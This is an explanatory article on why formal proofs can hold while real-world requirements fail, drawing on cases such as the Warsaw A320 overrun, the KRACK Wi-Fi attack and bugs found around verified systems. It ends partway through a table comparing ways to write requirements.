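# The gap between formal specifications and real-world requirements, and the use of human review to close it

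## What a verifier proves and what it never sees

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as a precise description requires. Chip makers apply it to processors, and railway and aircraft engineers apply it to control software. Its attraction is coverage: a test runs the system on one input, whereas a proof covers every input at once. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, take a method that does nothing but add two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests a second a computer would need almost 600 years to try them all. (The book prints 30,000 years, having rounded 2⁶⁴ up to 10²¹.)

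People begin with a *requirement*, something they need to be true in the world, usually stated in ordinary language, such as that the train doors stay shut while the train is moving. A person then has to write a *specification*, a mathematically precise statement that a machine can check a system against. A *verifier* is a program that proves that the system meets the specification, or searches for a case where it does not. The specification can differ from the requirement, and the verifier works only on the specification. People therefore have to do most of the work of finding the differences, including people who know trains or medicine but have never read a logical formula.

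### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the difference with a sorting routine. The requirement is to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in ascending order, which for an output list *out* of length *n* looks like this:

for all *i* and *j*, if 0 ≤ *i* < *j* < *n*, then *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*j*]

Suppose a sorting routine goes through the list only once, swapping neighbours that are out of order. A verifier can return a *counterexample*, an input or sequence of events for which the program violates the specification. One counterexample is [3, 2, 1], because a single pass turns it into [2, 1, 3], where 2 still comes before 1.

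A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification on every input. With *n* equal to 0, there are no positions *i* and *j* to compare, so nothing can be out of order. The verifier correctly reports success, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Amster and colleagues worked with a set of 62 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, each paired with an English description. The set includes 182 defective variants, in which the English and the formal contract no longer match. In one example, the description calls for removing the first element of an array, but the contract specifies removing the last. All 182 variants pass the verifier. They were selected for passing, so the number does not estimate how often such errors occur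 in practice, but it does establish that a pass from the verifier carries no information about this kind of error.

A verifier analyses a *model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For a sorting routine, the model mostly gives each instruction a mathematical meaning, often with idealisations such as integers that can grow without limit. For a level crossing, it also has to describe trains, sensors and a barrier, and any of these descriptions can be wrong.

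### How verifiers work

A *model checker* explores a model that an engineer supplies, made up of states (barrier up, train approaching) and the possible transitions between them. The tool starts from the initial states, follows every transition and records each new state until none remain. If the specification forbids certain states, the tool looks for them along the way. If the specification requires something to happen eventually, the tool looks for a loop in which the system could run forever without it happening. If it finds no violation, it reports that the specification holds for every reachable state of the model, and little else. If it finds one, it returns a trace, a step-by-step route from the start to the violation, which an engineer can replay. One 32-bit register can multiply the number of states by four billion, so the tool may run out of time or memory before it finishes. Engineers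 therefore shrink the model, for example by checking two processors instead of sixty-four, and the result then applies to the smaller model.

A *theorem prover* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq works from a proof instead of enumerating cases. The user states a theorem, for instance that the output of a sorting function is in order for every input list, and then supplies or guides a proof. A small trusted component checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of the logic. Because the rules include induction, a finite proof can cover lists of every length, which exhaustive search cannot do. If the proof succeeds, anyone can recheck it. If it fails, the tool displays the goal that remains open, and the user has to work out whether the theorem is false or the proof merely lacks an idea. Some provers include a separate search for counterexamples, but there is no upper limit on the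 effort a proof may take.

A *solver-based program verifier*, such as Dafny, falls between these in how much help it needs. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions (what callers must guarantee), postconditions (what the code then guarantees) and loop invariants (facts that stay true on each pass through a loop). From the code and annotations, the tool computes formulas that, if true, guarantee the postconditions. It passes the negation of each formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the tool reports that the code is verified. If the solver finds some, they form a candidate counterexample, and the tool points to the clause it could not establish. The solver may also stop without an answer, and correct code can fail because an invariant is too weak, so an error message does not always mean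 a bug. Pezzè and Young note that people can pick out a few false alarms with some effort, but cannot cope with a long list of mostly false reports.

All these tools take a model and a specification as input. An informal requirement such as "sort this list" plays no part in the calculation and appears at most as a comment that the tool skips.

### Always, eventually, until

A sorting routine finishes, so its specification can compare what went in with what came out. A signalling controller runs indefinitely, and its specification has to describe sequences of states. Engineers often write such specifications in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Most of them use these operators, where *p* and *q* stand for facts about a single moment:

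| In words | In symbols | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | □*p* or G *p* | *p* holds then and at every later moment |
| eventually *p* | ◇*p* or F *p* | *p* holds then or at some later moment |
| *p* until *q* | *p* U *q* | *q* holds then or at some later moment, and *p* holds at every moment before that |

The operators can be combined into formulas such as □(request → ◇grant), which means that whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows. The formula sets no deadline, so a system that grants each request after a thousand years satisfies it. An engineer who needs a grant within five seconds has to use a version of the logic that measures time, and write something like ◇≤5 instead of ◇.

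"Until" differs from its English namesake in a less obvious way. The instruction to keep the barrier down until the train has passed can be written as *down* U *passed*. This formula is false if a train breaks down on the crossing and never leaves, even though the barrier stays down and nobody is in danger. It is true if the train passes and the barrier then never rises, which leaves the road closed forever. Most people who gave that instruction would want the opposite result in both cases.

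### Verification and validation

The standard terms for this divide, verification and validation, come from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm in *IEEE Software*. Verification is usually summarized as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduces the longer definitions for students and credits them to the same article. These are less clear-cut. They define verification as determining whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Read literally, this definition of validation compares the finished software with a requirements document that may itself be wrong.

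Later writers moved the line between validation and verification to the specification, which is where it matters for formal methods. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes*, a paper on NASA's practice of hiring outside contractors to check its software, defines validation as checking whether the specification captures the customer's needs, and verification as checking whether the software meets the specification. He calls it misguided to confine validation to the beginning and end of a project, because needs change along the way, partly because new software makes new things possible. Starting early can also save money. He cites Boehm's finding that a requirements error can cost 100 times more to fix once the system is in operation than during the requirements phase.

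Pezzè and Young distinguish verification, which compares two descriptions, such as a specification and a program, from validation, which compares a description with actual needs. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals. A system can be either without being the other.

### Why validation does not reduce to proof

A proof derives formulas from other formulas. "Sort this list" is not a formula, so it cannot be a premise or a conclusion in a proof.

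Formalising the requirement can expose errors in a specification, but a person still has to decide whether the formal requirement is what the users need. Suppose an engineer writes a formula R, which requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. A verifier that compares the original specification with R will immediately find the empty list as an output that the original allows and R rules out. But no proof about R can establish that R is what the users need. If the items are hospital appointments sorted by date, R permits a program that shuffles all the appointments within a day. Perhaps this is harmless, or perhaps the receptionist had entered them in order of urgency. The engineer can write a stricter formula that keeps ties in their original order, but someone must then decide whether that formula is what the users need.

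In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a physicians' congress on nuclear war, Smith (1985) gives a similar example of a program that factors numbers. The specification requires two numbers A and B whose product is the input C. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14 and gets back 1 and 14. The obvious repair is to forbid the answer 1, but –1 and –14 still meet the specification. Smith concludes that what computer scientists call a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and he proposes calling it "relative consistency" instead. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson took the same position in a recent column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, and added that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

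A specification can also be too strict. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. A working refrigerator would violate it as soon as the customer put a running toaster inside or pulled out the plug. People would use common sense to exclude such cases, but a formal specification contains only the conditions that someone wrote down, and nobody can list every condition that matters.

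Smith's deeper worry is about the model behind the specification. Logic has a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but he sees no comparable theory of how a model relates to the world. In 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith thinks a correctness proof would probably not have helped, because a designer who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too.

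Proofs are still useful, and Smith agrees that trying to construct one often uncovers errors, because it forces people to state their model explicitly. Tools can also detect when a specification requires two things that cannot both be true, without any information about what people need. Such a check can show that a specification is bad, but never that it is the right one. Pezzè and Young give a small example of how to divide the work between people and machines. The rule that every significant technical term in a document must have a glossary entry is nearly impossible to automate, because "significant" is a matter of judgment. If people first mark the terms they consider significant, a program can check that each marked term has an entry. People still have to use their judgment, but their task is smaller and clearer.

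The judgment is also open to dispute, since the people involved may not want the same thing. Smith describes a chain from a public that wants peace, through a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, to a technician who writes code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. He asks whose intention a correct program is supposed to fulfil. Even mathematics, whose subject is already abstract, needs human understanding. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asks how such a proof could serve as evidence for Fermat's last theorem, and starts from the position that belief requires some personal experience of understanding, which involves intuition and other mental processes that nobody can formalise.

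### No agreed measure of a good specification

A shared standard would help people who must judge specifications. In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how people write and maintain specifications. Reporting on the meeting in *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and their fellow organisers acknowledge that little is understood about what makes a specification "correct" or "high-quality", or about how to check that it reflects what a user intends. The participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly anything a project produces, including the code. They gave up on a definition and instead discussed the properties a specification may have, such as being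 readable or analysable.

A working group of four people at the seminar put it most bluntly, saying that the field lacks shared definitions for the quality attributes of specifications. This is the judgment of a few specialists, not a survey result, though the organisers suggested much the same in their summary. The group described validation as ensuring that a formal model corresponds to the real world or to the picture in stakeholders' minds, and it named accuracy, completeness and generality as aspects of that correspondence. It blamed the neglect of validation on too little teaching, on methods that often suit only one domain, and on engineers who undervalue describing the world outside the software. One of the four, Pamela Zave of Princeton, also presented a formal model of network architecture at the seminar. By her count, 62 percent of the model's code is there strictly for validation.

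## How a proved property can hold while the requirement fails

Pamela Zave and the software engineer Michael Jackson worked out how specifications relate to requirements in their 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". A computer interacts with only a small part of the world. Passengers care whether the train is moving when the doors open, but a door controller cannot observe movement. It receives electrical pulses from an axle sensor and can switch a lock on or off.

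The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, gives Zave and Jackson's definitions. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". A domain assumption, K, describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification, S, is also a wish, but one a programmer can implement directly. In practice, S can only refer to events the machine takes part in, such as pulses and lock signals, while R can refer to anything the customer cares about.

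The three fit together in one line, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S. For the train doors:

- K: if the train is moving, the sensor sends pulses.
- S: if the sensor sends pulses, the lock is on.
- R: if the train is moving, the lock is on.

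R follows from K and S together, but not from S alone, because S doesn't mention movement. Suppose the driver brakes hard on icy rails, the wheels lock and the train slides. The axle isn't turning, so there are no pulses, and the controller may release the doors while the train is moving without ever violating S.

A program verifier usually proves that a program P meets S, given some assumptions C about the computer that runs it, such as its compiler, operating system and memory. In the same notation, this is C, P ⊢ S. People can rely on R only if both lines hold and both K and C are true. R can therefore fail because K is false, the model leaves out something that happens, S is wrong, C is false, the proof covers only part of P, or the verifier has a bug. The verifier can report success in all of these cases. If K and S contradict each other, they imply every possible R. This is one way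 to get a *vacuous pass*, in which a property holds only because the situation it is about never arises in the model.

### A false assumption: the Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One pilot and one passenger died. Polish investigators reconstructed the landing second by second from the flight recorders, and *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* reprints parts of their account with notes by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin.

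An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed in flight could cause a crash, so the designers locked them until the aircraft had landed. The computers had to infer the landing from sensors:

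| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Compression of the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each |
| Ground spoilers | The same, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | A wheel speed on both main landing gears above 80 percent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

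(The investigators' narrative of the accident gives the wheel-brake threshold as 72 knots.) The crew had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers in an emergency. For the reversers, the scheme looks like this:

- K: both shock-absorber switches are on exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the reversers unlock exactly when both switches are on.
- R: the reversers unlock exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

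The phrase "exactly when" makes K two assumptions. The first is that the switches come on only when the aircraft is on the runway. This keeps the reversers from deploying in flight, and it held at Warsaw. The second is that both switches come on as soon as the aircraft is on the runway, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce lift near the ground. The pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual advised, and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. A tailwind raised their ground speed to 170 knots at touchdown. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The crew mistakenly thought both sides were down. They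 selected full reverse and pressed the brakes, without effect. In those nine seconds the aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the 2,800-metre runway.

Once the left side settled, the spoilers were fully up within two seconds, the wheel brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full power after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

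The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels were spinning fast enough. This test assumed that the wheels of a landed aircraft spin at roughly the speed of the aircraft. But a wheel that carries little weight may not spin up, especially if its tyre is aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water. The investigators thought the aircraft had probably aquaplaned from the beginning of its landing roll. Both tests were therefore weakest in a fast, light touchdown on a wet runway.

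The logic was only part of what went wrong. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, above all the decision to continue the landing with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, and treated the braking design as a contributing factor. According to Ladkin's summary, they also calculated that a landing at that speed on standing water needed more runway than was available. But nothing in the account suggests that the computers deviated from their conditions, so a proof that the software met S would have been correct even though it would not have helped the pilots.

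The repair is not obvious either. If one compressed shock absorber were enough, the reversers could have unlocked much sooner at Warsaw. But they could also unlock on an aircraft that touches down on one wheel and bounces back into the air, and the right landing gear at Warsaw did bounce. Choosing between these risks takes someone who knows how aircraft land. Proofs about neural networks, including robustness proofs for image classifiers and proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, similarly depend on an assumption about which inputs will occur.

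### An event missing from the model: KRACK

Engineers can at least question a written assumption, but the earlier Wi-Fi proofs left out an event.

WPA2 is the security protocol that protected most Wi-Fi connections in the 2010s. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router go through a "four-way handshake" to agree on a fresh encryption key:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop picks a random number of its own, combines both numbers with a shared secret such as the Wi-Fi password to compute the key, and sends its number to the router.
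3. The router computes the same key and sends a message to confirm it, together with a second key for broadcast traffic.
4. The laptop *installs* the keys, meaning that it starts to use them for encryption, and sends a confirmation. The router then installs the key too.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof of this handshake. The proof established that the negotiated key is secret, according to security researcher Mathy Vanhoef's slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). Other researchers had proved the encryption secure. For more than a decade, nobody found an attack other than guessing the password.

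The encryption combines the key with a counter, which starts at 0 when a device installs the key and goes up with every message. Key and counter together generate a stream of bits *k*, and the device encrypts a message *m* by adding the stream to it bit by bit without carrying, an operation written ⊕. The encrypted message is *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. If two messages use the same key and the same counter value, they also use the same stream, and the stream cancels out:

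*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

The encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key. If two messages share a value, an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one message can compute the other.

In 2017 Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens found a way to make the counter repeat, which they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker sits between laptop and router and blocks the laptop's confirmation in step 4. When the router receives no confirmation, it sends its step 3 message again, as the standard allows. The laptop accepts the message, installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to 0. Its next messages reuse counter values, and the attacker can decrypt them. With one of the three encryption schemes that WPA2 offers, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

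On the day the attack became public, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how it could have been possible despite a formal proof. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake is still true. The theorem about the encryption is also true, since it applies only if counter values never repeat. Meeting that condition required each device to install a key only once, and neither proof established this. The handshake proof was about who knows the key, and the encryption proof assumed the key was used correctly. Vanhoef told his audience that nobody had proved the combination secure.

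The repairs show how hard it is to find missing events by thought alone. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different version. In 2018 they bypassed both versions. One bypass used sleep mode, a power-saving feature that looks irrelevant to security. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for formal modelling.

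Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to contain the KRACK attack. They describe the 2005 work as proof sketches of the core components, and their own model adds retransmission, sleep mode, key renewal and the encryption of ordinary traffic. Protocol verifiers traditionally assume perfect cryptography, in which an attacker can decrypt a message only by knowing its key. No search can find KRACK under that assumption, because reusing a counter value does no harm in the model. Cremers and colleagues therefore added a rule that lets the attacker exploit such reuse, and the attacks appeared when the model had no countermeasures. With certain countermeasures in place, the verifier proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof covers the protocol's design, but a router's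 software can still depart from that design.

### Bugs around three verified systems

Researchers have also verified programs that people can run. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of them. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, often by keeping copies of the same data, even when machines crash or the network loses messages. IronFleet and Verdi implement protocols by which servers agree on the order of operations. Chapar is a data store meant to prevent anyone from seeing an effect before its cause, such as a reply before the question.

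The researchers read the code and the specifications, and they ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. In total they found 16 bugs: 2 in specifications, 11 in interface code and 3 in the verification tools. (One passage in the article mentions four tool bugs but describes three.)

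One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, which could lead a bank to carry out a withdrawal twice. IronFleet's server filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that it allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known S omitted this, but they disagreed that R included it. They did not regard the omission as a bug because the guarantee they had set out to prove did not, as they understood it, include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

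The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts an announcement. A second user who can see the announcement should also be able to see the photo, and the program was supposed to check this. But the check mistakenly used "post" instead of "photo", so it tested whether the announcement was non-empty. The program reached the check only if the announcement read "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

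The interface code, which the researchers call the shim layer, connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its interface code used UDP, a way of sending packets that can lose or duplicate them. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold. This was correct, but it only restates K, S ⊢ R, and K was false because UDP does not guarantee those properties. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

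One of these crashes came from code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for every entry that a recovering server had missed, and each call used a little memory. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the memory for these calls ran out and the lead server crashed. The proof established what the function returns if it has enough memory to finish. Here it did not have enough, so C, in the notation above, was false.

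The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, the output gave an error count that left out the crash, then reported the crash on a later line. The program stopped reading after the error count and reported success, even for code that asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution also included incompatible library files that made the solver crash, so users could encounter the bug without doing anything unusual.

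None of the 16 bugs was in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the project and searched specifically for such errors. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four established systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 reports concerned the protocol. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are far larger and have many more users, whereas the verified ones were research prototypes. They attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A wrong implementation can pass only if the specification or the verifier also contains an error that hides that particular mistake.

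This is good evidence that the proofs worked, though it comes from three systems and one team, and a search can miss bugs. It also suggests that testers should focus on the interface code, specifications and tools rather than the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for only those parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The faulty interface components were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on.

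### A verified compression library

A case from April 2026 follows the same pattern with newer tools. Kim Morrison, a developer of the theorem prover Lean, created a compression library called lean-zip in about two months, with some 660 sessions of the AI coding agent Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems is that for every input *d* smaller than a gigabyte:

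decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a library verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up, then told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated and deliberately malformed files and found two bugs.

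The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. Each entry in a ZIP file begins with information that includes the size of its compressed data. The archive reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte file that listed this size as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, crashed the program.

The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra space used for bookkeeping. If a file gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23. A 64-bit number cannot hold this, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, which could overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4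 up to that point. It belongs to C because Lean's proofs assume the runtime is correct.

The agent found no memory errors in the application code itself, which the blogger considers the more remarkable result. But the theorem above covers only files that lean-zip compressed. It doesn't cover an attacker's file, so someone who wants to open attachments from strangers needs a different theorem.

Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, which has a formal proof. According to the lean-zip post, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and its verified optimisation passes had none.

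Developers and users may also disagree about what "verified" covers. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. However, anyone who installs a library also gets any unverified code it contains.

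Errors in the core of a proof checker are rarer but do occur. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for a bug in the *kernel*, the small component that checks every proof. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes another such bug, where a false proof also passed a recent version of Lean's main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Both kernel bugs required special code that manipulates Lean's internals, so an honest user was unlikely to trigger them by accident, but they matter more when someone writing a proof has a reason to cheat.

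### Telling the kinds apart

In *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), Hillel Wayne sorts failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions, but says the boundaries are fuzzy. His example is binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list. Programmers proved it correct for integers of unlimited size, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. One can say that they proved the wrong property, or that they wrongly assumed integers cannot overflow.

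People sometimes knowingly choose a weaker property. Wayne collects verified versions of "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Users want the results to line up on the screen, but the proofs are about the number of characters. Some writing systems build one visible letter from several characters, so the function adds too little padding to text in those systems. Wayne notes that the stronger property would require a proof about Unicode, the standard for encoding text, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long. It is also hard to define mathematically when people will see two lines as aligned.

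It helps reviewers to ask who could have noticed each problem, because different problems require different expertise. A logician could have studied the A320's conditions without thinking of a light touchdown in the rain. Finding the problem with IronFleet's build tool required software knowledge that a pilot's training would not have provided.

| Kind of failure | Example | How it shows itself | Review that can catch it |
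|---|---|---|---|
| False domain assumption | Warsaw: "on the runway" taken to mean "both shock absorbers compressed" | The system follows its specification and does the wrong thing in the world | Domain experts go through the written assumptions and look for conditions that would break each one |
| Event missing from the model | KRACK: a device installs the same key twice | The theorem stays true while an attack or accident takes a route that the model lacks | People who know the equipment or the standard compare its events with the model's, especially repeats, losses and restarts |
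| Specification too weak | IronFleet: no rule against carrying out a request twice | A deliberately broken program still passes | Engineers break the program on purpose, and domain experts judge behaviour that the specification allows |
| Specification too strict | The barrier formula that a broken-down train violates | The verifier rejects behaviour that is harmless | Domain experts review the counterexample |
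| Check that cannot fail | Chapar's photo check; vacuous passes | The property passes whatever the system does | Automatic checks, before any expert spends time on it |
| Fault in unproved code or in the platform | Verdi's snapshots; lean-zip's archive reader; Lean's runtime | Crashes, lost data or security holes in the running system | Engineers list what the proof leaves out, then review and test that code |
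| Error in the verification tool | IronFleet's build tool; Lean's kernel | A false statement passes | Engineers feed the tool programs that ought to fail, and recheck proofs with an independent checker |

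## Writing down requirements and assumptions, and assigning reviewers

Before anyone can review a specification, the team has to write down what its symbols stand for, which assumptions about the world the safety argument depends on, and who has to confirm each of these. Otherwise a pilot, for example, cannot object to an assumption that only the programmer knows about.

Writing down requirements can take more effort than people expect. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions who use theorem provers and program verifiers, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine participants worked in industry and 14 were students, but 27 of the interviews dealt at least partly with industrial projects. The researchers were surprised to find that the bottleneck in some projects was writing the specification, not completing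 the proof. One participant said the difficulty was putting an intention into writing at all, whether formally or informally. Eleven considered verification feasible or useful only where the requirements are well defined.

The interviews don't establish that specifications are usually the harder part. Twelve of the 30 participants named the proof as one of the most challenging parts, while seven mentioned the difficulty of expressing requirements formally. The questions were open, so a low count may only mean that a topic didn't come up. Seventeen participants also develop tools they use, which may make proofs seem easier to them than to other engineers.

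### What each symbol stands for

Renaming the symbol *locked* to *x7* would not change a verifier's proof, because the verifier does not use the name's meaning. A useful glossary entry ties the symbol to something a person can observe. For the train doors, the entry might define *locked* as true when the bolt has moved at least 15 millimetres into the door frame. A maintenance engineer can check this with a ruler and, unlike with the definition "the door is locked", has a reason to ask how the controller detects it. The engineer may then point out that the controller has no sensor on the bolt, only a record that it sent a command to the lock motor. The team then needs two symbols, *lock_commanded* and *bolt_in_frame*, and an assumption that the second follows from the first.

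The entry should also give the unit. NASA's *SWE-055*, a handbook page on validating requirements, cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The interface documents called for metric units, but a file in the ground software supplied data in English units. According to the handbook, validation could have caught the mismatch and prevented the loss.

The team also has to separate what is true of the world from what the system must bring about (K and S in the earlier notation). The wording doesn't show which is which, because engineers write "shall" for both. For example, "The axle sensor shall send pulses while the train is moving" is an assumption, or a requirement for the sensor's supplier. It can't be a specification for the door controller, even though it is worded like one, because the controller can't make the sensor send pulses.

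FRET, a free requirements tool from NASA, helps with this sorting. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) explains that users label each variable as an input, which the system monitors, or an output, which it controls. A statement that mentions only inputs is therefore about the world. Users can also define internal names as abbreviations, and they can link each variable to a signal in the engineering model so that its name refers to something definite.

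### A register of assumptions

An assumption register is a table with one row for each domain assumption. Each row lists the evidence for the assumption and names an owner who knows enough to say whether it is true. The row also describes a *runtime monitor*, a small program that checks the system in use and reports when the assumption fails.

Take an imaginary infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein. The nurse enters a dose rate *D* in milligrams per hour and the drug's concentration *C* in milligrams per millilitre, and the software runs the pump at *D*/*C* millilitres per hour. If the bag's real concentration is *C*′, the patient receives *D* × *C*′/*C*. Suppose the prescription is 2 mg per hour, the nurse enters a concentration of 1, and the bag contains 5. The patient receives 10 mg per hour, although a proof that the software computes *D*/*C* correctly still holds.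 Three invented entries for this pump could look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Runtime monitor | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concentration that the nurse enters is the concentration in the bag | Hospital pharmacist | Laboratory tests of sample bags against their labels | The pump scans the bag's barcode and refuses to start if the numbers differ | A bag with the wrong label |
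| One turn of the motor delivers 0.1 ml, within 5 percent | The manufacturer's mechanical engineer | Bench tests with new and worn tubing | A drop counter raises an alarm if 100 turns produce fewer than 190 or more than 210 drops, at 20 drops per ml | A needle that has slipped out of the vein |
| A nurse reaches the pump within two minutes of an alarm | Head nurse of the ward | Response times over several weeks, including nights | The pump times each response and calls a second nurse after two minutes | A nurse who silences the alarm without fixing the cause |

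A monitor reports a failure only after it has begun, so the team must also decide what the system does next. Even stopping the pump could kill a patient who depends on the drug to keep up their blood pressure, so a clinician should make that decision. A monitor also needs a source of information other than the one it is checking. At Warsaw, a monitor that read the A320's shock-absorber switches could not have detected that one of them came on nine seconds late.

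Brugger and colleagues found that teams typically rely on reviews and tests to check what a proof assumes about unverified code. If someone later changes that code, the assumption may become false, and the verifier cannot detect this. The researchers suggest runtime monitoring as one remedy, but they consider how to provide strong guarantees when some code is unverified an open research problem.

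FRET can export requirements to Copilot, a tool for monitoring programs as they run, so engineers don't have to write monitors from scratch. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe monitors they built by hand from FRET requirements for a robotic arm designed to grab spent rocket stages in orbit. They ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, and found errors in the requirements themselves. The same technique also works for any assumption about something the system can sense.

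Thinking of the assumptions in the first place is harder. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar thought language models could help by suggesting failure scenarios that experts overlook. But Chechik and colleagues report that the group considered it a bad idea for non-experts to model a domain this way, because non-experts cannot judge the suggestions.

### Four ways to write a requirement

The team also has to choose a form for each requirement. Free text is the easiest to read and the least precise. A *specification pattern* pairs a fill-in-the-blank sentence with a matching formula for a common kind of property, such as "this never happens" or "this always follows that". Structured English restricts the writer to a small grammar that a program can translate into logic. An engineer can also write the requirement directly in logic.

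| Form | Example | What a domain expert can check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The doors shall stay locked while the train is moving | Whether this is the right aim | Exact timing, and what counts as "moving" |
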